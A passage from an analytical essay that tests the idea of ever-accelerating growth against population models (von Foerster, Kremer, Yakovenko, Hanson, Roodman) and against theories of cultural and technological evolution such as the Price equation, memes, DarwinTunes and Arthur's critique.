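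The typical estimate lay about 7 percent from the curve. The paper also claimed that, with the formula and the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If that were true, the same process would have been at work for over a thousand years.

The paper was partly a joke. It ran the formula backwards to place a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. But it also seriously proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

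### When the population left the curve

The date has passed without incident, as UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported. The table compares the formula's results, using the constants published in 1960, with mid-year United Nations (UN) estimates.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
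| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the population fell below the prediction around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms found it still above the prediction in 1994, according to the abstract of his talk *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The two dates are close enough that the difference could come from the choice of population figures.

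The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3 percent in 1963, when the formula required only about 1.6 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The population therefore rose above the curve at first. By the mid-1970s the growth rate had fallen below what the formula required, but the curve took almost twenty more years to catch up with the population. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

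Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. The average woman had about four in the mid-1970s and has about 2.2 today, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Before fertility fell, more food and better medicine had meant more surviving children and a larger population. In richer societies, parents used the extra income in other ways and had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is roughly what von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for. They had discussed taxes and legislation, but in most countries parents chose to have fewer children without being forced to. China was the main exception.

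The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, gave a further reason in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He said that the rapid population growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once most children survive, child death rates can't fall much further. A steep fall in child deaths can therefore raise the growth rate for two or three centuries and make population growth look hyperbolic, but it can happen only once.

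### Kremer's model

Ediev also thinks the good fit may reflect a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge and knowledge keeps more people alive. The economist Michael Kremer worked out this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), explaining why the growth rate should rise in proportion to population.

Kremer assumed that land is fixed, so each additional farmer adds less food than the one before. Like the economist Thomas Malthus, he also assumed that population grows when people have more than they need to survive and shrinks when they have less. Income per person therefore stays near subsistence, and the level of technology determines the size of the population, so a better plough leads to more people but not to higher incomes.

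In the other half of the model, Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of how many others there are. An idea takes no more work to invent when a million people will use it than when ten will, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Doubling the population therefore doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves. Since technology sets the size of the population, the population's percentage growth rate doubles too, which gives dN/dt = N²/C.

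Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years, and found that periods with more people generally had faster growth. The end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago, provided something closer to an experiment. Rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world, so people on each side could no longer share inventions. If the model is right, regions that started with more land, and so more people, should have advanced faster and become more crowded by the time European ships reconnected them. To check this, Kremer compared the regions' population densities around 1500.

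| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.4 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

The order is close to what the model predicts. Europe, Asia and Africa had iron and ocean-going ships, and the Americas had cities and farming. Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower that mainland Australians used. On Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the inhabitants died out thousands of years after the sea cut them off.

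Some of these figures are doubtful. Kremer's source gave the Americas 14 million people, whereas the geographer William Denevan later estimated about 54 million. Denevan's estimate would raise the density to 1.4 people per square kilometre, still well below the Old World. Tasmania may have been more densely settled than mainland Australia, although Kremer's model predicts higher density in the larger region.

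The larger problem is that the regions differed in more than size. The biologist Jared Diamond has argued that Eurasia had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, and an east-west axis that let crops spread without a change of climate. Much of Australia is desert, and people had reached the Americas only a few thousand years before the seas rose. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of more inventors from the effect of more useful plants and animals. The comparison makes Kremer's feedback believable, but it doesn't show whether the feedback had the particular strength that the hyperbola requires.

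### Could Charlemagne have predicted the date?

If population had followed a single hyperbola throughout history, any two population figures would give the same end date. The number of years left at the end of a period is the period's length times the starting population, divided by the population increase. In Kremer's series, population rises from 900 million in 1800 to 1,625 million in 1900. The time left in 1900 is therefore 100 × 900/725, or 124 years, which gives an end date of 2024. The next table repeats this calculation for other periods, with the UN figure for 2020 added to Kremer's series.

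| Period | Population (millions) | Implied end date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | about AD 15,000 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | about 560 BC |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | about AD 420 |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | about 2790 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | about 2330 |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 | about 2160 |
| 1700–1800 | 610 to 900 | 2010 |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 2024 |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 2030 |
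| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 2029 |
| 1990–2020 | 5,333 to 7,887 | 2083 |

The date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity hardly changes from 1700 to 1990, so the curve describes growth in those three centuries very well. Before 1700 the date varies by thousands of years. For example, growth between AD 1 and 800 in this series puts it at about 3500, some 1,500 years later than the data after 1700 do.

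The economist Javier Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error in an essay discussed in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall thinks von Foerster and his colleagues took the conditions of their own time for permanent features of the world.

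### Yakovenko's four stages

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) divides the last 12,000 years of population history into four stages and fits different equations to them.

| Period | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BC | exponential |
| 3000 BC–AD 1700 | slightly faster than exponential |
| 1700–2000 | hyperbolic, with an end date of 2030 |
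| since 2000 | slowing towards a peak |

Yakovenko's abstract gives 2,080 years as the time the population in the earliest stage took to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, but the text gives 2,800. The text is almost certainly right, because Yakovenko multiplies the growth time by 390 million people to get the constant C for the period before 1700, which he gives as 1,090 billion person-years. A growth time of 2,800 years gives 1,092 billion, and 2,080 gives only 811 billion. The abstract of his talk *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* rounds the figure to 3,000. With a growth time of 2,800 years, the population doubled about every 1,940 years.

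A single equation covers the first two stages:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C.

The first term gives ordinary exponential growth, with T now standing for the growth time, and the second gives hyperbolic growth. When there are few people, the second term is tiny, so growth looks exponential. The second term becomes larger than the first only once the population passes 390 million, which the fitted curve does in 1191. This curve also has an end date, but it is the year 3130. On this curve, today's population would be about 0.8 billion.

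Around 1693 the constants change. The growth rate roughly quadruples within a short time, and the end date moves 1,100 years earlier, from 3130 to 2030. If a single feedback had driven all of history, the constants would have stayed the same. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of the industrial revolution to about 1700, but his statistical method assumes that history consists of six difficult steps, so it can't be used to show that there were steps.

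Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. But two quantities that both rise for three centuries will usually correlate closely. Hardly anyone outside Britain burned much coal in 1700, and China's population roughly doubled during the eighteenth century without it. Historians often credit that growth to new crops, such as maize and sweet potatoes, and a long period of peace. Coal can therefore explain only the later part of the change that began around 1700.

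For the years after 2000, Yakovenko changed the formula so that it could not reach infinity:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²).

The 32 is a number of years chosen to fit recent data. It keeps the denominator from reaching zero near 2030, while far from that date the curve is almost the old hyperbola. The curve therefore peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. Yakovenko's explanation is that population can't change much faster than one human lifetime allows.

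This forecast is already failing. *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (Scoop, 2024) gives the UN's figure of 8.2 billion for 2024, and Kurier gives about 8.3 billion for 2026, which is above the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion with four years still to go. The World Bank figures Yakovenko used are slightly lower, but they had reached 8.06 billion in 2023 and were growing by roughly 70 million a year. At that pace, they too would have passed the predicted maximum by the middle of 2026.

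The UN expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and to be 10.2 billion in 2100. Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier, and his date is about as early as the lowest scenarios. The fall he predicts after the peak is harder to believe. To reach 5.82 billion by 2062, the world's population would have to shrink by about 1.1 percent a year on average. Japan, one of the oldest societies, now loses 0.77 percent of its population a year because deaths exceed births. Yakovenko's curve falls this fast because it is symmetric, and nothing in the population data requires such a fall.

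### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson instead argued in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the economy grows at a steady percentage rate for a very long time, then switches quite suddenly to a much faster steady rate. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he gave the doubling times as about 250,000 years for foraging, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry.

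On a graph covering two million years, a series of such modes looks like a hyperbola. Both start slowly and get steeper, and a few straight segments can follow a smooth curve closely. The two descriptions differ between the jumps, where Hanson's growth rate should stay level instead of rising with the population.

In Kremer's series, the population grows 85-fold during the farming era, between 5000 BC and AD 1500. Hyperbolic growth would have raised the growth rate 85-fold too, but it fluctuates between about 0.03 and 0.14 percent a year, and is lower in the first millennium AD than in the three millennia before it. The average doubling time over the whole period is about 1,000 years, close to Hanson's 900. Yakovenko's curve shows some acceleration in this era, but its growth rate only about doubles between 3000 BC and AD 1700, while the population grows twelvefold.

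Hanson's scheme also has weaknesses. Each new mode adds a starting date and a growth rate, which makes the scheme easier to fit to the data than a curve with two constants. Its 15-year doubling time for the industrial mode also fits some decades better than others. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, world output grew by nearly 5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, a rate that doubles output in about 15 years. Over the next three decades it grew by little more than 3 percent a year, which doubles output in about 22 years.

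In Hanson's scheme, farming grew about 280 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. He forecast that another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. This forecast rests on two ratios that differ by a factor of more than four. The scheme also doesn't explain what causes a jump, so it allows for another one but gives no reason to expect it.

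### Economic output

Economic output needs separate treatment because people have become richer as well as more numerous since 1800. Bellina and colleagues fitted world output from the year 700 to 2018 and found that it rises more steeply than population, in proportion to 1/(T − t)². Dividing output by population leaves 1/(T − t), so income per person should also have followed a hyperbola. But most economic historians think ordinary incomes hardly rose before the industrial revolution, which Kremer's model also requires. The steeper rise in output therefore comes mostly from the last two centuries.

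In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman tried to allow for chance by using a stochastic model, which includes random shocks. In his model, a lucky or unlucky century changes the path from then on, whereas in an ordinary curve fit, every departure from the curve counts as error. This let him calculate how likely each new figure was, given the earlier ones, and estimate a range of possible end dates instead of one.

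Roodman applied the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his best fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half, so output reaches infinity in finite time, with a median date of 2047. He didn't expect infinite output, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. In his view, it showed that the long-run economy is unstable and that steady growth is not its natural condition.

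The model's single curve fits some periods badly. Growth during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries was faster than the model predicted from earlier history, and growth since the 1970s has been slower. A run of good luck followed by bad luck could produce this pattern, but a jump to a new, roughly steady growth rate could produce it without relying on luck.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that population estimates for ancient and prehistoric times are too unreliable to show whether growth sped up steadily or in bursts. Estimates of early output are worse, since most are just the population estimate multiplied by an assumed income. Without these early estimates, the evidence for a single curve comes largely from the rise around the industrial revolution, which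 every theory of long-run growth includes.

The figures in this section support his point. For 3000 BC, Kremer's series gives 14 million people, while Yakovenko's fitted curve gives about 49 million. For AD 1, the 1960 formula gives 95 million and Kremer's series 170 million. Small changes in such numbers have large effects on the table of end dates. Some estimates put the population in AD 1 at about 230 million, and using that figure moves the end date for the following thousand years from about 2790 to about 7560.

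### One process or separate jumps

Garfinkel's objection applies to both sides, because data too poor to establish hyperbolic growth are also too poor to rule out some gradual acceleration within the farming era. But hyperbolic growth is the stronger claim, since it requires the growth rate to have risen in proportion to population for thousands of years. Neither Kremer's figures nor Yakovenko's come close to that pattern before 1700. Although the series differ, they all show two large changes, one after the start of farming and one around the industrial revolution. A few separate jumps therefore describe the record better than one accelerating process.

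Kremer's feedback could still have worked throughout. More people probably did produce more ideas, but the effect of each idea on growth varied, whereas it is constant in the single curve. A new crop or energy source could raise growth far more than a larger population alone would have. Once people used their gains to live better instead of having more children, further gains stopped increasing the number of inventors.

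The similar end dates for population and milestones are not evidence of a single process either. Bellina and colleagues point out that in the 1960 formula the number of people goes to infinity as C/(T − t), while in Korotayev's formula the rate of new milestones does, and the number of milestones rises far more slowly. In their model, population growth comes from interactions between pairs of people, while new milestones come from combining any number of earlier ones. The pair model is doubtful as demography, since people in a country twice as large do not each have twice as many children, but this doesn't affect the difference between a total and a rate.

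If growth accelerated in jumps, no formula can predict the date of the next one. Farming and industry each depended on something new that no one could have predicted from earlier growth rates. A third jump would also need a new cause, perhaps AI that could do the inventing that a growing population used to do.

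## Does culture meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection?

According to the telescoping argument, farming and science are later stages of the same process that produced animals. Population figures can't establish this, because two unrelated processes can both speed up. A better test is whether beliefs and skills change by the same mechanism as genes.

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must have different traits, those differences must affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. None of these conditions requires DNA, so they could apply to anything with ancestors and descendants. In *Cultural Evolution*, the psychologist Alex Mesoudi (2011) gives a similar list of variation, competition and inheritance, and stresses that the theory is falsifiable because evolution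 does not happen if any of the three is missing.

At first sight, culture seems to meet the conditions easily. It varies, with thousands of languages in the world. Its variants compete, because nobody can learn every song. They are also inherited, as when children grow up speaking like the people around them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, Charles Darwin endorsed the linguist Max Müller's view that shorter and easier words keep winning a struggle for life, and added that this is natural selection.

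The word "bus" shows why the case is less clear. It began as "omnibus" and could have taken over in two ways. Perhaps some people already said "bus", and more learners copied them than copied the people who said "omnibus". Or perhaps people learned "omnibus" and shortened it themselves. English ends up with the same word either way, but only the first involves selection.

### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a way to separate the two. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes his equation in a form equivalent to

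Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here *z* is a measurable trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. In a cultural case, *w* is the number of people who learn from a given person, divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if people with high values of the trait attract more learners and negative if they attract fewer. Δz is the difference in the trait between a learner and the teacher. Its average, E(wΔz), counts each teacher once for every learner and measures change during transmission.

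Suppose four builders make canoes that weigh 90, 85, 75 and 70 kilograms, an average of 80. Four apprentices then learn the craft, each from one builder. The table shows three ways the average could fall to 75.

| What happens | Apprentices per builder, from heaviest canoe to lightest | Selection | Transmission | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentices prefer light canoes and copy them exactly | 0, 1, 1, 2 | −5 kg | 0 | 75 kg |
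| Each builder has one apprentice, who makes the canoe 5 kg lighter | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −5 kg | 75 kg |
| Apprentices prefer heavy canoes but make them 10 kg lighter | 2, 1, 1, 0 | +5 kg | −10 kg | 75 kg |

A museum curator who knew only the average weights so far could not tell these histories apart, but the averages would later diverge. If every apprentice goes on making canoes 5 kg lighter, after six generations the average is 50 kg, well below the lightest canoe at the start. This improvement accumulates without selection, because each generation begins where the last one stopped. If apprentices instead copy exactly but prefer light canoes, the average stops falling at 70 kg, because nobody makes a new design.

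The psychologist Daniel Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated the same three situations with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each learner took five singers as models, and the trait was how unpredictable a song was. Songs became more predictable, and so easier to sing, along almost identical curves in all three situations: when learners preferred predictable songs, when they chose models at random but simplified what they heard, and even when they preferred elaborate songs but forgot the difficult parts.

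In genetics, a steady trend towards a useful trait is good evidence of selection. Mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, so change during transmission usually averages out to about zero. But people learn with goals in mind, and they forget and simplify in consistent directions, so a steady trend in culture is poor evidence of selection.

Some critics call the equation empty because it holds for any two generations. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing but values it as a definition of selection. What counts as selection also depends on the choice of unit. An apprentice who imagines ten hulls and builds the best one has selected among hulls, but the equation, applied to builders, counts the result as transmission. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. His idea would make the apprentice's choice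 part of an evolutionary process of selection, but only if the ten hulls were blind guesses rather than designs based on an understanding of, for example, why thinner planks weigh less.

### Memes

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that spreads from brain to brain by imitation. His examples included tunes, catchphrases, clothing fashions and ways of making pots. He regarded memes as replicators, meaning that people copy them and that a meme's properties affect how often people copy it. A meme can spread without benefiting its carriers. For example, some chain letters spread because they threaten bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain.

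The psychologist Susan Blackmore took the idea further in *The Meme Machine* (1999), arguing that once human ancestors could imitate, memes changed the course of genetic evolution, because people with bigger brains were better at picking up useful or fashionable behaviour. The view that memes are replicators supports the telescoping argument more than any other position, because it makes culture a second round of the process that began with genes.

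Natural selection requires copies accurate enough for it to act on the same variant over many generations. But people usually change a story a great deal when they retell it. In his foreword to Blackmore's book, Dawkins answered this objection with two imaginary chains of children. In one, each child copies the previous child's drawing of a Chinese junk, and the boat soon becomes unrecognisable. In the other, each child teaches the next to fold a paper junk, and the twentieth boat may be as good as the first. If one child folds a corner carelessly, the next still understands that the corner should meet the middle. Dawkins concluded that instructions can pass down the chain intact even when their products vary.

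The anthropologist Dan Sperber replied in 2000 that the paper boat is an argument against memes. A child who corrects a careless fold has to work out what the folder was trying to do, because the correct fold isn't in the model. In true copying, whatever makes the copy resemble the original has to come from the original. Telephone numbers and prayers that people learn word for word come close to this standard, but political opinions and styles of cooking do not.

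### Evolution without replicators

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich think culture can evolve without memes. Their mathematical models track the distribution of beliefs or skills in a population and include rules for how people choose whom to learn from. One such rule is prestige bias, a tendency to learn from people whom others respect. People may see that a farmer does well without knowing why, so copying his practices in general is a reasonable bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes fieldwork in Fiji by Henrich and James Broesch, who found that people seen as successful in one area, such as growing yams, were also asked for advice in others, such as fishing.

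Another rule is conformist bias, which means adopting the majority's behavior more often than someone copying a random person would. If 70 percent of people use chopsticks, someone who copies a random person has a 70 percent chance of using them. Someone who watches three people and does what most of them do has a 78 percent chance. If everyone learns this way, 78 percent of the next generation will use chopsticks, and 88 percent of the generation after that. The philosopher Tim Lewens thinks the evidence that people have this bias is weaker than it looks.

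These rules can produce selection in Lewontin's sense. In Egozi and Ram's model (*Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, 2024), a preference for copying successful people effectively acts as natural selection.

Henrich and Boyd also argued in 2002 that culture can preserve traditions even when individuals copy badly. In the chopsticks example, suppose that one learner in ten misunderstands and adopts the other custom. If people copy at random, the errors gradually erase the tradition, and the 70 percent majority shrinks to 52 percent after ten generations. If each learner follows the majority of three people, the 70 percent majority grows and settles at about 85 percent. Accurate copying by individuals is therefore not essential. This removes the main objection to memes, that people copy too inaccurately, but also the main reason to propose them, that cultural evolution needs accurate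 replicators.

Biased learning can also work against genetic selection. In nineteenth-century Italy, the average number of children per woman fell from about five to two. Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who pioneered these models, argued that women had picked up the preference for small families from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. If daughters had learned only from their own mothers, large families would have remained more common, since women from large families would have made up more of the next generation. In their model, the decline also required women to be willing to adopt the preference for small families while it was still rare, rather than simply adopt the most common local preference.

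Nettle questions whether cultural transmission is inheritance at all. He imagines one researcher suggesting an idea to another, who drafts a paper and sends it back. The first finds a mistake, and the second changes her next talk. Each has influenced the other several times, so neither is the ancestor, and there is no way to count descendants. Most models avoid the problem by assuming that a person acquires each trait once. That fits how children learn the sounds of their native language, but not how adults form political opinions. One could instead treat each performance of a song as a descendant of earlier performances, but then the inheritance system belongs to the songs, and people are only the environment in which they evolve.

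### Rebuilding instead of copying

Sperber argues that culture is stable because people rebuild ideas from fragments, and their minds tend to rebuild them in similar ways. If someone sees a five-pointed star for a moment and is asked to copy it, they will draw a star, even if the original had a crooked arm. The star survives a long chain of people because they all already know what a star is, while a meaningless scribble changes with each copy. Sperber calls the forms towards which people's versions drift "attractors".

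An experiment by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008) supports him. They taught volunteers an invented language of random syllable strings, which named pictures of coloured shapes moving in different ways. Each volunteer's test answers, including the mistakes, became the language the next one learned. Over ten learners the language became easier to learn, but mainly because many pictures came to share a name. When the researchers repeated the experiment and removed most of the duplicate names before passing the language on, the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and motion. Nobody had designed this structure, and no learner had preferred one teacher to another. But removing the duplicates was itself a kind of selection, so the most language-like result did not come from transmission alone.

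Henrich and Boyd accepted that attractors exist and tried to show that selection still decides the outcome. In their example, people may think of the moon as anything from a lump of rock to a being with feelings, but in-between ideas are hard to hold, so almost everyone ends up at one of the two extremes. The extremes then behave like discrete replicators, and even a slight tendency to copy people who hold one belief determines which belief wins. Sperber and Nicolas Claidière replied in 2007 that this result follows from assuming that attractors work with certainty. If attractors only make a person more likely to move towards one belief than another, attraction and selection both affect the final result.

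Experiments with stories suggest that both forces matter. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas, whose work Nettle discusses, separately measured which stories people chose to read and how people changed them in retelling. Disgusting details had an advantage in both choosing and retelling.

### DarwinTunes

To test what selection alone can do in culture, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues at Imperial College London built DarwinTunes, a program that breeds short loops of music (*Evolution of music by public choice*, 2012). It had no composer, and listeners decided which loops would reproduce.

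The population was 100 eight-second loops descended from two random ones. The loops used simple sine waves because listeners might have liked or disliked a real instrument for its own sake. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) notes that the researchers fixed some rules in advance: four bars, four beats to the bar and the twelve-note Western scale. Visitors to a website scored loops from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". Whenever 20 loops had scores, the program discarded the worst ten and paired the best ten as parents. It then mixed each pair's musical code and added random mutations to make 20 new loops, which replaced the 20 scored ones and completed one generation.

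| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Listeners | 6,931 |
| Ratings | 85,533 |
| Generations | 2,513 |
| Loops created | 50,480 |

That is an average of about 12 ratings per listener and only 1.7 per loop, so one or two people often decided a loop's fate. Selection was noisy but still effective. *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (Imperial College London, 2012) reports that in a separate test, volunteers who didn't know how old the loops were consistently preferred the more evolved ones. As the loops evolved, their chords became clearer and their rhythms more complex.

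Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that the loops' appeal rose rapidly for about the first 600 generations, then changed little over the remaining 1,900. The loops were still some way from the combination of chords and rhythms that listeners would have liked best. Using the Price equation, MacCallum and colleagues attributed the plateau mostly to falling fidelity of transmission. Listeners were still choosing better loops, but the offspring were losing what had made their parents good. Mixing two loops can separate notes that work only together, and a random change is more likely to spoil a good tune than a bad one.

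The plateau in DarwinTunes is a reason not to assume that evolution will keep accelerating. Success made further improvement harder, even though listeners continued to select. The researchers thought that changing the rates of mutation and mixing might restart improvement, but that would be a change to the program rather than a result of selection.

The experiment shows that audiences can create pleasant music by choice alone, but not that real music develops this way. The program satisfied Lewontin's three conditions because the researchers wrote them into it. In a letter, *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, Claidiere, Kirby and Sperber (2012) objected that DarwinTunes assumes rare and random changes, whereas musicians change tunes often and on purpose. They pointed out that Kirby's language experiments had produced similar order without selection.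 *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* takes their objection as a reason to study the makers of music as well as its audience. A songwriter, for example, can rewrite a weak chorus before any listener rejects it.

### Fracchia, Lewontin and Gould

Lewontin himself did not think his conditions explained much about culture. In "Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia objected that theories of cultural selection break society into separate items that individuals acquire and pass on, and so leave out institutions and power. For example, Spanish gained more speakers in Mexico than Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, because of conquest, epidemics, law and schooling. A modeller can record the difference as higher cultural fitness, but the fitness figure adds nothing to this explanation.

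The sociologist W. G. Runciman defended cultural selection in a reply, and in 2005 Fracchia and Lewontin answered that historians can always describe events as selection, but that doing so explains nothing. That claim is too strong. In biology, too, fitness is only a summary until someone finds out why one moth survives and another is eaten. Historians can also learn something new from some models. Few people would have guessed, for example, that the small-family preference could spread only if women adopted it while it was rare.

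The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould instead objected to the term "cultural evolution". He wanted to replace it with "cultural change", because culture differs from biological evolution in two basic ways. First, people can pass on what they have learned during their lives, as Medawar's blacksmith does when he teaches his trade. Second, animal species that have separated rarely merge again, while cultures constantly borrow from each other. Europeans, for example, adopted potato farming from South Americans instead of developing it themselves.

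Neither difference rules out selection. Bacteria pass genes between distantly related species, and many plant species began as hybrids, so biologists already study lineages that join. *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance* describes a small demonstration of selection on acquired traits, using music stored as DNA. In each of four rounds, a noisy recording altered the score, 13 volunteers picked the version they liked best or disliked least, and that altered version became the starting point for the next round. Inheritance was "Lamarckian", but the listeners could still select. In the Price equation, however, whatever people learn and pass on is change during transmission. The more culture improves this way, the less of its improvement comes from selection, so Gould's point about acquired traits still counts against treating cultural change as Darwinian.

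### Mesoudi's comparison with Darwin's evidence

Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Kevin Laland responded to the critics in 2004 by comparing the evidence for cultural evolution with the evidence in *On the Origin of Species*. The table lists their main points with examples.

| Darwin's point | In species | In culture |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | breeds of pigeon | languages and religions |
| Competition | more young than can survive | more words and stories than anyone can remember |
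| Inheritance | offspring resemble parents | children learn the local language |
| Accumulated change | an eye improves in small steps | mathematicians build on earlier proofs |
| Adaptation | thick fur in the Arctic | warm clothing in the Arctic |
| Convergence | wings in birds and bats | writing in Mesopotamia and Mexico |
| Loss of function | wings of flightless birds | the silent "k" in "knight" |

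Darwin made a good case for evolution even though he knew nothing about genes and his own theory of inheritance was wrong. Mesoudi and his colleagues argue that a case for cultural evolution likewise doesn't have to wait until someone finds a cultural gene. This is a good answer to critics who demand discrete units. It also applies to artefacts, where the record of descent is often easier to follow.

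The comparison between cultural and biological evolution is weaker when it comes to adaptation. Darwin explained how organisms could become well designed without a designer, but Arctic clothing had designers, even if none of them understood everything about it. Listing parallels doesn't show how much of the design came from people choosing among existing coats and how much from people making better ones.

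### One process or two

Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, distinguishes cultural evolutionary thinking, which studies how cultures change at the population level, from cultural Darwinism. A similar distinction between a weak and a strong claim is useful here. The weak claim is that culture changes by descent with modification, so today's languages and customs are altered versions of earlier ones. Almost everyone in this debate could accept that, and there is good evidence for it. The telescoping argument depends on the much stronger claim that biological and cultural change are one continuous process, so a trend in biological change can continue in cultural change.

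Even if culture met Lewontin's conditions, that would not establish the strong claim, just as meeting Medawar's broad definition did not. Bacteria and elephants both evolve by natural selection, but nobody would use the evolution of bacteria to forecast that of elephants.

The physicist Brandon Carter's *Hominid evolution* (2011) is one of the few attempts to connect genetic and cultural evolution numerically. Carter divides human evolution into a genetic phase, in which brains grew, and a "memetic" phase, in which technology and population grew. He assumes that strong selection drove both and that progress in each was proportional to population size. From this he tries to explain the constant in von Foerster's population formula, about 200 billion years in his version, as a human generation of 20 years multiplied by the roughly ten billion bits of information in the genome.

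The match is only approximate, and much of the genome has no known function, so it is unclear why every bit should count. Carter starts from the analogy between genes and memes, so his result can't be independent evidence for that analogy. He thought in 2011 that population had not yet clearly departed from the formula, but it was already far below the formula's value.

Genes and culture affect each other. Whiten, Hinde and colleagues (2011), in *Culture evolves*, reject the idea that culture separates humanity from the rest of nature, and emphasise the links between culture and evolutionary biology. Genetic evolution produced the brains that make culture possible, and dairy farming later favoured genes that let adults digest milk. But cultural change can also work against genetic selection, as it did when Italian women began to have fewer children, so the two are not a single process with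 a single direction.

Fracchia and Lewontin also distinguished Darwinian theories of culture from an older kind, in which societies pass through a fixed series of stages towards a higher form. Healy's sequence from hominids to agriculture to industry looks more like the older kind. Natural selection follows no fixed series of stages, so even if culture were fully Darwinian, it would not follow that a successor to humankind is due.

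## Does technology descend with modification as species do?

Tools and machines are the part of culture most likely to resemble species. Many survive for centuries with a date and a maker's name on them, so researchers can often check who copied whom. Technology also matters a great deal to the telescoping argument because many of its later milestones are inventions.

An evolutionary account of technology requires evidence that each design has traceable ancestors and differs from them by small changes, which later designs inherit. It also requires evidence that selection helps shape designs. If engineers worked out every improvement in advance and buyers merely accepted it, designs would still have ancestors, but natural selection would not have shaped them. Gray, Greenhill and Ross propose looking for descent with modification using the statistical methods biologists use to reconstruct family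 trees, though they warn that cultural histories, like biological ones, are often far from tree-shaped.

### Arthur's theory of combination

In *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur accepts that variation and selection improve a technology once it exists. Makers try different designs of helicopter or mobile phone, and later models inherit the features of those that do better. But he argues that this can't explain how a radically new technology begins. No series of small changes turns an aircraft's piston engine into a jet engine, or an electromechanical calculator into a computer.

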